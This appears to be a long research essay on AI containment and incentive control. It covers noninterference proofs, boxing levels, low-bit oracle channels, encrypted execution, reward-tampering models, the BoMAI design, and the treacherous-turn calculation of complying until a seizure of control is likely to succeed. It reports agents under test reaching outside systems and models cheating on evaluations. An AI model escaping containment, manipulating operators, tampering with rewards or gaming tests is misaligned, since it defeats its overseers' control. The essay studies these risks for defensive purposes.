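For example, suppose a machine keeps one counter for an AI and another for a clerk. Each can add 1 to their own counter, and the clerk's screen shows only the clerk's counter. If the AI adds 1, the clerk adds 1 and the AI adds 1 again, the screen shows 1. It would also show 1 without the AI's two commands, and removing the AI's commands from any other sequence wouldn't change the screen either. Now suppose an engineer adds a "busy" light to the screen that comes on after three commands in total. The light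 is on after the full sequence but off when the AI's commands are removed, so the AI interferes with the clerk.

Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one. Goguen and Meseguer later reduced the task to checking single steps, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a clear version of their result, called the unwinding theorem. The verifier first decides which states "look the same" to the clerk, and then shows three things:

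1. If two states look the same to the clerk, the clerk gets the same output in both.
2. If two states look the same to the clerk, they still do after the same command in each.
3. A command from the AI leaves the state looking the same to the clerk as before.

Noninterference then follows by induction on the length of the sequence. In the example, two states look the same if the clerk's counter has the same value in both, and the original machine passes all three checks. The machine with the busy light fails the first check, because two states can have the same value on the clerk's counter while the light is on in one and off in the other.

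The proof holds whatever program issues the AI's commands. The engineers verify the container, which they designed, rather than the program inside it, so the proof avoids the undecidability that makes it impossible to judge arbitrary programs perfectly.

A proof that nothing leaks applies only to the model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that users could also get information outside the system, and did not try to describe how. They also excluded user authentication, equipment faults, and cases where someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. A model with no clock has no timing channels, so a proof about it can't rule them out in the real system.

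The definition also assumes that the machine's initial state contains no sensitive information, as Purdue University's *Noninterference* lecture slides make explicit. This assumption is hard to apply to a trained AI, because what it has learned is in the machine before anyone gives a command. Suppose an earlier training run left a message in a file that the clerk can read. The message is there after both the full and the purged sequences of commands, so the definition does not count it as interference.

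Strict noninterference between an AI and its keepers would also make the AI as useless as a box that releases only a constant signal. Rushby's report deals with systems that must let information through at chosen points. His main example is an encryption controller, where messages can pass from the plain-text side to the network side only through an encryption device or a bypass for the address headers. In his model, one side can affect the other only if one of these approved components acts in between.

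An AI box could have the same structure, with a filter between the AI and the people. A proof would then show that nothing bypasses the filter, but not that the filter stops the right things. Rushby says of his approved components that "it is a separate problem to specify what those components must do."

Even specialists can easily get these definitions wrong. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of such approved channels was incorrect, as they themselves recognized, and he argues that a later theorem by two other researchers was also wrong. He therefore had a computer check his own proof.

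### A kernel with a proof

The best-known attempt to prove such guarantees for working code involves seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the machine, so a mistake in it can defeat every other barrier. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its mathematical specification describes. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved that, in a suitable configuration, the kernel also enforces a form of noninterference between the programs it separates.

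The original proof assumed that the compiler, the startup code, a small amount of assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The hardware assumption remained, and the noninterference proof left out timing channels. That proof also holds only if operators switch off devices that can write directly to memory, since these can bypass the kernel.

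The hardware assumption has failed in practice. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let programs read memory the hardware was supposed to keep from them. A correct proof about the kernel's code could not have ruled this out, because the processors did not behave as the model assumed.

Modern AI systems also need far more than a small kernel. They run on clusters of machines with graphics processors, and the Linux kernel that usually manages those machines has tens of millions of lines of code. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) singled out graphics drivers as a considerable risk because they are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. They suggested restricting the requests programs can make to these drivers, but were not sure how best to address the problem.

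### Confining an AI

Lampson worried about a program whose dishonest author had written a leak into it, but a confined AI might look for leaks itself. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, connected Lampson's work to AI by defining an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". He took the word "leakproof" from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed whether people could study a superintelligence without letting it influence the world. Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for communicating with a confined system and hoped it might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from the system's answers.

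Babcock and colleagues then tried to turn the idea into an engineering program, expanding a shorter paper from 2016. They started with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals and abilities. They assumed that an advanced AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources. They thought that even if this assumption proved false, it would still be useful as an upper limit on the difficulty of containing the AI. They took the AI's abilities from a list by Bostrom that includes strategy, hacking and social manipulation, and matched each to a kind of escape. For instance, an AI skilled at hacking would look for software flaws, and one skilled at social manipulation would try to manipulate the staff.

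They wanted a container to meet three criteria. It had to be sound, so that after enough independent review people could justifiably trust it. It had to cover the full range of ways in which advanced AI might arise. And it had to be convenient enough that researchers would not break something essential to get their work done. The last criterion conflicts with the others, so they distinguished three levels of containment by cost:

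| Level | Cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, with a simple setup | Firewalls, software sandboxes, ordinary virtual machines |
| Medium | Within the same order of magnitude as working without it | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers, outside supervision tested by drills, specialized hardware |
| Heavy | Very high, with much reduced usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, encrypted computation, a data center in a very inaccessible place |

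Babcock and colleagues doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence. Critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined, and the rate of discovery suggested that there were many more. But they expected a developer who adopted heavy containment in a competitive race to fall behind, so developers are least likely to use the kind of protection that a superintelligence would require.

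Their solution to unreliable parts was to combine several dissimilar barriers, with alarms between them. If three barriers each had a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together in only one case in a thousand. Independence is doubtful, because a flaw in a shared processor, or one engineer with access to every layer, could defeat all three. Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, warned that teams who develop barriers separately may leave gaps between them. They also judged that the language for describing containment was not yet precise enough for practical use. They argue from analogies with image-generating networks and offer no model of a container, so the weakness they identify is plausible but they don't measure it.

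Babcock and colleagues noted that physically disconnecting the machine from the internet does not protect the tests and monitoring systems from tampering, or stop the AI from modifying the hardware it runs on. They also wanted to control what enters the box, because psychology books, software manuals or facts about the staff could help the AI escape. Restricting information this way conflicts with teaching the AI human values, which requires information about what people want that is also useful for manipulating them.

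They agreed with the critics that containment is no long-term solution. They saw it as a tool for testing AIs while researchers develop systems that share human values or accept correction, because experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get such properties right on the first attempt. A box would have to hold only during the tests, but it would have to contain whatever AI the researchers were testing.

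### What a few bits can do

An AI that people consult must have at least one open channel, but its keepers can limit how much the channel carries. An answer of *k* bits is one of 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible messages, so a ten-bit answer is one of 1,024. A hundred one-bit answers can carry as much as a single 100-bit message, which is one of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possibilities. At eight bits a character, that is enough for twelve characters of text.

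A count of the bits an answer carries has to include everything the keepers can observe. If the system can also refuse to answer, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and carries up to 1.58 bits. If it can choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments at which to reply, the timing can add almost ten more bits. Keepers can remove the bits carried by timing by releasing every reply on a fixed schedule, which is an example of Lampson's masking.

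Babcock and colleagues credit Yampolskiy with a stricter arrangement, in which the keepers securely shuffle the answers to a small number of yes-or-no questions before anyone reads them. If the keepers retain a record of which answer belongs to which question, a hundred answers still carry 100 bits. If they discard it, they learn only how many answers were "yes". That count has 101 possible values and carries less than seven bits, but the keepers can no longer use the individual answers.

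Yampolskiy also proposed asking the AI only "safe questions", which people could answer themselves given enough time. In his example, scientists have two possible cancer cures that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. They ask the AI which to try first. Suppose exactly one of the cures works. A coin toss would lead to it after three or six years, or four and a half on average, while a correct answer would always lead to it after three. Compared with a coin toss, an honest AI would therefore save a year and a half on average, and a hostile one could waste no more than that.

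This example follows a general rule. Suppose someone secretly replaced the AI's *k*-bit message with *k* coin tosses, and let *q* be the probability that some disaster would then follow. Each message would come up with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so *q* is at least 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> times the probability of disaster after the worst message. An AI that chose the worst message could therefore raise the probability of disaster to at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *q*, which is double *q* for a one-bit message.

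Whether that is reassuring depends on *q*. If a random answer would lead to disaster one time in a million, the AI can raise the chance to at most two in a million. But if the keepers ask whether the system is safe to connect to the internet, and will do whatever the answer recommends, a random answer would connect it half the time, and the AI can make sure of it with a single bit. A gigabyte of random noise would do nothing. The number of bits determines how many messages the AI can choose from, but the harm depends on what people do after reading the one it chooses.

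A short message is still easier to guard against than a long one. With two possible answers, the keepers can decide beforehand what they would do after each and check whether either plan is dangerous. After a hundred such answers, the upper bound on the risk is 2¹⁰⁰ × *q*, which is useless unless *q* is smaller than about 10⁻³⁰. Nobody can review all the possible sequences either. Even if each question is safe on its own, the series might lead a research program somewhere its leaders never considered.

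*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* describes restricted channels as encouraging progress toward stopping even a superintelligence from tricking an operator. That optimism is reasonable for a few carefully chosen questions, but operators who find the answers useful will want to ask more. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that a system that only answers questions still leaves people open to traps and social engineering, or to becoming dependent on it. A long series of correct answers could produce that dependence without any hidden message.

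### Running an AI under encryption

Another proposal, which Babcock and colleagues list under heavy containment, is to run the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version hides numbers by adding secret ones. To add 12 and 30, the owner of the data adds the secret numbers 500 and 700 and sends 512 and 730 to another computer. That computer, which never has access to the 12 or the 30, returns the sum, 1,242, and the owner subtracts 1,200 to get 42. Practical schemes support both addition and multiplication, which is enough to build any calculation of a fixed size.

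A box that used homomorphic encryption would encrypt the AI's program, inputs and intermediate results. Everything the machine stores or transmits would look like random data to anyone without the key. The machine could not branch on the AI's intermediate results, because it could not decrypt them. Homomorphic encryption would therefore close many covert channels at once, including some that nobody had thought of, whereas masking can only close the channels that someone has listed.

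The guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. It also ends when someone decrypts the output, so a manipulative answer is as dangerous as it would be without encryption. And the keepers can't monitor the AI's internal processes unless they decrypt them or run the monitoring under the same encryption.

Running an AI system under encryption is too slow to be practical for now. The slowdown varies widely with the task and the hardware, but common estimates for ordinary processors range from thousands of times to about a million. A reply that takes one second without encryption would take almost three hours at a slowdown of 10,000, and eleven and a half days at a million. Special-purpose chips are reducing the slowdown, and researchers have run small language models under encryption, but doing the same with today's leading systems is still far from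 feasible.

### Would good requirements be enough?

Against this background, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) seem surprisingly confident about capability control. In *Superintelligence Safety*, they approached the subject through requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing and writing down what a system has to do. They thought engineers could express most of Bostrom's capability control methods as constraints, and that the field's existing theory and practice would most likely be sufficient to handle them. They expected motivation selection to be much harder, because a superintelligence might create new goals while running, and existing theory did not cover that.

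The contrast has some merit. Goguen and Meseguer's definition is a precise constraint on a container, and engineers can state it without knowing what the AI wants. They can also impose it on the ordinary hardware and software around the AI, so the AI does not have to understand or agree to it. Cutting a cable, for example, does not require the AI's obedience, so it avoids Kaindl and Ferdigg's worry that a malevolent superintelligence would ignore instructions, however well written.

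The requirement that no information leave except through the filter is clear, but engineers can meet it only by finding and blocking every other route. Lampson thought this possible in principle, though he doubted that there was a rigorous way to confirm that every route had been found. Kaindl and Ferdigg concede elsewhere in the paper that no general solution to incomplete specifications seems feasible at present. They are discussing the goals people might give a superintelligence, but the problem applies equally to a container specification that omits the power supply. Their claim is plausible if "dealing with" capability control means expressing it as requirements. They offer no argument that a system built to those requirements would contain a superintelligence.

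### Sandboxes in 2026

Developers now test AI agents every day in sandboxes, typically software containers or virtual machines with rules about which network addresses the agent may reach. These are mostly the tools that Babcock and colleagues classed as light containment. They suit the work because an agent that writes software needs files, a command line and often some access to outside packages, and a developer may run thousands of tests at once. No major developer is known to have published a noninterference proof for the complete environment in which it tests its most capable agents.

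In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* made a similar disclosure in August. The boundaries the testers had specified differed from the ones that actually existed. Goguen and Meseguer divided securing a system into four steps: finding out what its users need, stating that as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They considered only the last step purely mathematical. Even a flawless proof would not have corrected a mismatch between the model and the running machines.

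Testers can narrow that gap by checking the running environment itself, including every connection they believe they have closed, and by repeating the check whenever the configuration changes. They have to do this before they know how capable the agent is. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was especially relevant to groups that did not yet have a dangerous system, because it might keep a system from escaping before its makers realized that it was dangerous.

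## Can rewards held by humans keep a smarter agent cooperative?

Bostrom's reward scheme works only if the system wants the reward and cannot get it another way, whereas a box restrains a system regardless of what it wants. Of his other incentive methods, social integration relies on the power of other agents, and anthropic capture relies on the system's doubts about what is real. Researchers have mostly studied agents that maximize a numerical reward, and their results are discouraging for humans trying to control an agent more powerful than they are.

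### Reward tokens

Nobody appears to have published a formal model of Bostrom's cryptographic reward tokens. *A path to AI* (2017) quotes his description and develops the idea informally. It describes a system that needs a stream of keys to decrypt the data it runs on, which makes the data its "oxygen". People would produce the data, and the system would have to find some economic activity to pay for the keys. The paper acknowledges that the system might use powerful computers to get around the encryption.

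Suppose each token is a random 256-bit number, and the system holds only a fingerprint of it, which it can compute from the token but cannot reverse. The system can then check a token, but its chance of guessing one is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. This prevents forgery, but the system could still steal the tokens, or trick or threaten the people who release them. A model would have to include these attacks. It would also have to include defenses such as splitting each token among several holders, which would force the system to reach more people.

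The scheme also makes the system impatient, because each token supplies 99 percent of the utility still available. A system that gave up the next token to secure all the later ones would keep only 1 percent of that utility. This is a good deterrent to slow takeovers, and it does not weaken as the system collects tokens. It does not deter a theft quick enough to deliver the next token on time. *Superintelligence 13* suggested steep discounting of future rewards as a topic for further research.

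### Agents that can alter their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modeled agents that can access their own reward signal. The agents are variants of AIXI, and each has a "delusion box" between it and the world that it can program to change its observations before they arrive. Nothing else in the environment can read the program, so nobody can punish the agent for using it.

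A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximizes reward, can set the delusion box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. At first, it is unsure whether the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Trying to use the box is worth at least *p*, since it yields 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Honest work is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), which assumes the full reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore try to use the box if *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and may do so at a lower probability. If honest work yields 0.9, this threshold is about 0.91. An agent that is certain the box exists will use it unless honest work already yields the maximum reward.

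Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations will fake those observations if that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs will make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge will not use the box constantly, because it learns little from inputs it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. They argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once the delusion box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent loses reward only if something changes its code. Rewards from its keepers no longer matter to it, and their remaining threat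 is to modify it or switch it off, which it has reason to resist. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems, and they expect a learning agent only to approach the same behavior in the limit.

In reply, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defining an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of on its observations. Such an agent gains nothing from a false picture, because it knows that the picture does not change the world. The proposal requires an accurate model, but Hibbard pointed out that agents without one have simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

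### Removing the motive to tamper

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a related principle called current-RF optimization. RF stands for "reward function", the rule that calculates the reward. The agent evaluates possible futures with the reward function it has now, even if that function would be different in some of them.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each part it assembles and can assemble 100. It could instead assemble nothing and rewrite its reward function to issue 1,000 points. An ordinary reward maximizer rewrites the function because 1,000 points is more than 100. A current-RF optimizer scores both options with its current reward function, which gives 100 points for assembling the parts and none for rewriting the function, so it assembles the parts.

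The robot might also put fake parts in front of the sensor that counts them. Today's reward function would award points for the fakes, so current-RF optimization alone does not prevent this. The longer technical paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), therefore distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It analyzes both with causal influence diagrams, graphs of how an agent's decisions affect other variables and its reward. To remove the motive for input tampering, the paper bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, an idea close to Hibbard's. It concludes that combining the two kinds of design principle can remove the motives for both kinds of tampering.

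This improves safety but makes an incentive method harder to apply. The redesigned robot wants assembled parts and does not care whether it receives rewards, so its keepers cannot control it by withholding them. The redesign is a form of motivation selection, and it works only if the reward function describes what people want. The robot may also have a reason to stop its keepers from changing the function, since a later version with other goals would assemble fewer parts. The 2019 paper considers agents that ignore this effect and so have no such reason.

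### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. They argue that no observation can show such an agent that its goal is what the reward stands for rather than the reward itself. In an article for The Decoder, they concluded that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent.

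A thought experiment by Cohen and colleagues starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. All the agent's experience fits both the distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera reads. The agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the paper, which would refute the distal model. After that, the agent would get the most reward by controlling the camera's input and preventing anyone from ever interfering.

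In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen went through the six assumptions behind this argument and the conditions under which some of them fail:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.** The podcast's hosts challenged this with Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which disputes that trained agents want reward at all.
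2. **It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** Cohen himself designed a pessimistic agent that violates this assumption, but he expects normal progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it.
3. **It does not start with an overwhelming bias toward the distal model.** Cohen thinks a chess program would have that bias, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. One host suggested training the agent on examples that mark the false number as wrong. Cohen thought this might make the proximal model more complex, and he wanted researchers to investigate it.
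4. **Experiments are cheap.** They are not cheap for a myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, because a test uses up much of the time it cares about.
5. **Some available course of action would let it secure its reward against people.** One host objected that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have failed at it. Cohen agrees that the assumption fails for a suitably boxed agent, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes a design meant to leave an agent no motive to act outside its room.
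6. **It would beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.** A host asked whether a rival AI could hold the agent back. Cohen replied that two agents of similar ability would do better to cooperate and secure both their rewards, leaving people out.

The dispute over the first assumption matters most. In the hosts' version of Turner's objection, training resembles breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter, where none of the dogs has to know about the selection or want anything from it. The hosts also pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't aim for that. Cohen answered that evolution is slow, and that a training algorithm can use a model of the world to test behavior in situations that haven't occurred yet. He also thinks an agent could hardly become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it.

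His answer is most convincing for agents that must learn new tasks after training, because they need some observation that indicates how well they are doing. It is less convincing for a system that carries out familiar tasks from habit. Turner's objection does not make the incentive method work, because humans cannot restrain a system by threatening to withhold a reward it does not want.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, also treats tampering as the rational choice for an agent that maximizes reward. Its example is a grizzly bear that realizes it can take the fish its trainer has been handing out. The paper adds that an agent that might be able to tamper later has reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now.

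### What compliance has to pay

Suppose an agent will act for 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 0.9 for each step it complies, for a total of 900. Trying to seize the reward process at the start yields 1 per step if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt has an expected reward of 1,000 × *p*, so the agent complies only if *p* is below 0.9.

The keepers could instead give a reward of 0.999 per step, which raises the threshold to 0.999. But the agent's chance of success rises with its ability, and the reward cannot exceed 1. Capping the reward does not remove the motive either, because, as Cohen notes, a reward maximizer would act to reduce its risk of losing the maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

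*Safety Cases* (2024) contains a similar calculation. Developers give a system a reward of 0.9 by default, between 0.9 and 1 if it completes its task, and 0 if they catch it trying to do something unacceptable. Since the maximum reward is 1, misbehavior can increase the system's expected reward above the default only if its chance of being caught is below 0.1. The calculation applies to a system that cares only about its next reward. The paper also discusses a different incentive, giving AI systems freedoms such as owning property, and warns there that strongly superhuman systems might easily subvert incentive structures by taking resources and evading monitoring.

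The agent may also doubt that the keepers will pay. In the following table, a seizure that succeeds removes this risk:

| Pay per step | What the agent believes about payment | Expected total from compliance | Complies while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | It is certain | 900 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | It is certain | 999 | 0.999 |
| 0.999 | There is a 5% chance that it never comes | 949 | 0.949 |
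| 0.999 | There is a 0.1% risk at each step that it stops for good | 631 | 0.631 |

The last row is the most worrying because a risk of one in a thousand per step sounds small, but over 1,000 steps it leaves only a 37 percent chance that the keepers are still giving rewards at the end. Over ten steps, the same risk would lower the threshold only to about 0.994, so the agent's distrust of the keepers matters less if the agent is impatient. Cohen likewise finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards within the next hour. He adds that the agent might break the clock that marks the end of the hour, so the keepers also have to consider how long that would take.

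Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that an AI's choice between cooperation and aggression depends on the expected utility of each. He suggested building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap in utility between cooperation and successful aggression. Bostrom's keepers would find it hard to make such commitments credible, because a superintelligence might be better than they are at estimating how likely they are to keep their promise.

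An agent that expects to become more capable can also comply now and seize the reward process later. Suppose its chance of success is 0.5 now but will be 0.99 after step 600. Seizing the process now is worth 500, and complying throughout at 0.9 a step is worth 900. Complying for 600 steps and then seizing it is worth 540 + 396 = 936, more than either. This strategy is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and the agent behaves exactly like a loyal one for the first 600 steps.

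### Larger penalties

Keepers could also punish a failed attempt. If the agent loses *L* points a step after failing, the threshold becomes (0.9 + *L*)/(1 + *L*), which is 0.99 when *L* is 9. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), by Koen Holtman, uses a similar idea to protect the part of an agent that contains its reward function. Holtman caps the reward the agent could gain by tampering and reliably outweighs it with a penalty for breaches. He warns against making the penalty arbitrarily large and calls managing the agent's motivations a balancing act. The sensors that detect a breach also need protection, because the agent might attack them.

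*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent deterred by a penalty that nobody has to impose. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as −*L* are possible. After long experience of high rewards, it becomes confident about familiar situations but remains wary of new ones. For example, if *L* is 99 and the agent gives a new scheme a 99 percent chance of yielding 1 and a 1 percent chance of yielding −99, the scheme's expected value is 0, so the agent prefers familiar work that yields 0.9.

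The agent also has one or more mentors, which may be people or trusted AI systems. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times to learn from what the mentor does. The chance of a random handover at step *t* is *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that its reward-maximizing part never causes an event of a given kind before a mentor has, provided that a sufficiently short program could recognize such events from the history of actions and observations.

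This improves on a penalty that weaker overseers must enforce, because the agent's caution does not depend on their strength. But if the mentor does something dangerous, the design no longer protects against that kind of event, and the guarantee may not cover harms that only a long program could recognize. The agent is also based on AIXI, so no computer can run it exactly. The formal model assumes that the handover mechanism sits outside the environment, where the agent cannot tamper with it.

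### Cheating in current models

AI models already raise their scores without doing the assigned work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test contained over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model tried to improve its performance by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow.

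The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, but cautions that the instructions given to a model can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

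A year earlier, the same organization's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks and in under 1 percent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see how the research tasks were scored.

These results support part of the theory. Such models, trained to achieve high scores, sometimes pursue the score at the expense of the task, even when the rules forbid it. This suggests that the gap between a reward and its purpose also exists outside thought experiments about AIXI.

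The cheating does not show that the models want reward in Cohen's sense. A model under evaluation normally receives no reward, because its training is over. Bengio and colleagues expect a trained agent to keep pursuing the rewards it anticipates even if they never come, while on Turner's view the model may be repeating habits that training reinforced. Either account could explain the cheating.

METR also did not design its evaluation to test whether the prospect of losing a reward deters a model. To test that, researchers would have to vary the reward for compliance and the chance of getting away with cheating, then check whether the model's behavior changes near the predicted threshold.

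## Can a boxed agent be designed to gain nothing from acting outside?

An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to seize control of the process that issues it, and its operators' rewards and penalties restrain it less as it grows more capable. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) to try to remove that reason. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes the design, in which the agent works inside a box and can earn reward only there. The researchers proved that, under two main assumptions, BoMAI will probably end up with no use for power over the outside world. The proof covers what happens after enough time has passed, and critics have mostly worried about what could happen before then.

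### A sealed room and a short horizon

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps form episodes of a fixed length. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the total reward of the current episode.

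Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.8 a step, or 80 in total. At step 60, BoMAI finds a way to persuade the operator to leave and arrange a takeover that would bring it the maximum reward of 1 a step for the next million episodes. An agent that counted those episodes would value the plan at about 100 million. BoMAI counts only the current episode, so it values the plan at 48, the reward for the first 60 steps, and keeps working to earn 80.

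BoMAI neither gains nor loses anything from what happens outside the room, which removes a motive for causing harm there but gives it no motive to avoid doing so. If a remark earns a high reward and also leads the operator to do something terrible a week later, the harm does not lower the remark's value to BoMAI.

All of this depends on how well the room isolates the operator. The researchers propose a glass box for the operator, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer's memory is wiped and explosives destroy the installation. The researchers also consider whether the operator could send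 signals by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford the box.

### What the causal diagram leaves open

The argument for BoMAI uses a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph Everitt and colleagues used to analyze reward tampering. Each variable is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means that the first directly affects the second. Some nodes represent the agent's decisions, and others represent the rewards it tries to maximize. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to one of those rewards.

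In BoMAI's diagram, two paths matter:

- action in episode *i* → room → reward in episode *i*
- action in episode *i* → room → outside world → room in episode *i* + 1 → reward in episode *i* + 1

The outside world can affect reward only in the next episode, and BoMAI ignores that reward during episode *i*. It therefore has no incentive to control the outside world.

However, the diagram describes the real setup, while BoMAI plans with a world-model that it has to learn. That model may be wrong early on. More experience should correct such errors, but it might never correct one particular mistake.

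The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number that memory holds later, after the operator has left. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would eventually change the number. Ordinary experience cannot rule this belief out as long as nobody tampers with the memory. With this belief, BoMAI might expect to earn 80 in an episode through honest work but 100 through tampering, so it would again have something to gain from acting outside.

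*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that an agent may behave badly even if the causal diagram of its situation looks safe. This applies to any safety argument that considers the real causes but not the agent's beliefs about them.

### A charge for memory

The fix is to bias BoMAI from the start against the belief about the memory cell. Each candidate world-model is a Turing machine that reads BoMAI's actions and prints observations and rewards. The machine has two work tapes and runs in two phases. During an episode, it can use only a tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape but cannot print anything.

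A model in which the operator's entry determines the reward can pause its simulation of the outside world during the episode and update it afterwards, when memory use is not limited. If the reward instead depends on what the memory cell will hold next week, the model has to simulate events through next week before it can output today's reward. It must do that on the short tape, so it should need more tape cells than the first model.

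BoMAI's prior, its set of starting weights, gives less weight to models that need more cells. A model's weight is proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the number of cells and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight, and ten extra cells divide it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Suppose the model with the frozen world needs 1,000 cells, the model with the memory cell needs 1,010, and they are otherwise equally likely. The frozen-world model starts out 1,024 times as probable, and that ratio holds as long as the two make the same predictions. BoMAI plans each episode with the single most probable model, so it would use the frozen-world model.

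The penalty on larger models does not keep an inaccurate smaller model ahead for long. If the larger model assigned twice as much probability as the smaller one to what happened on ten occasions, the two would become equally probable. This is deliberate, because BoMAI has to be able to learn about a complicated world.

The successor paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), corrected an omission in this count. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal state, so they counted ℓ + log₂ *S* cells, where *S* is the number of states. Doubling the number of states now adds as much to the count as adding one cell. They also specified how the prior should favor simple machines, which the first paper had left open.

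### What the two theorems guarantee

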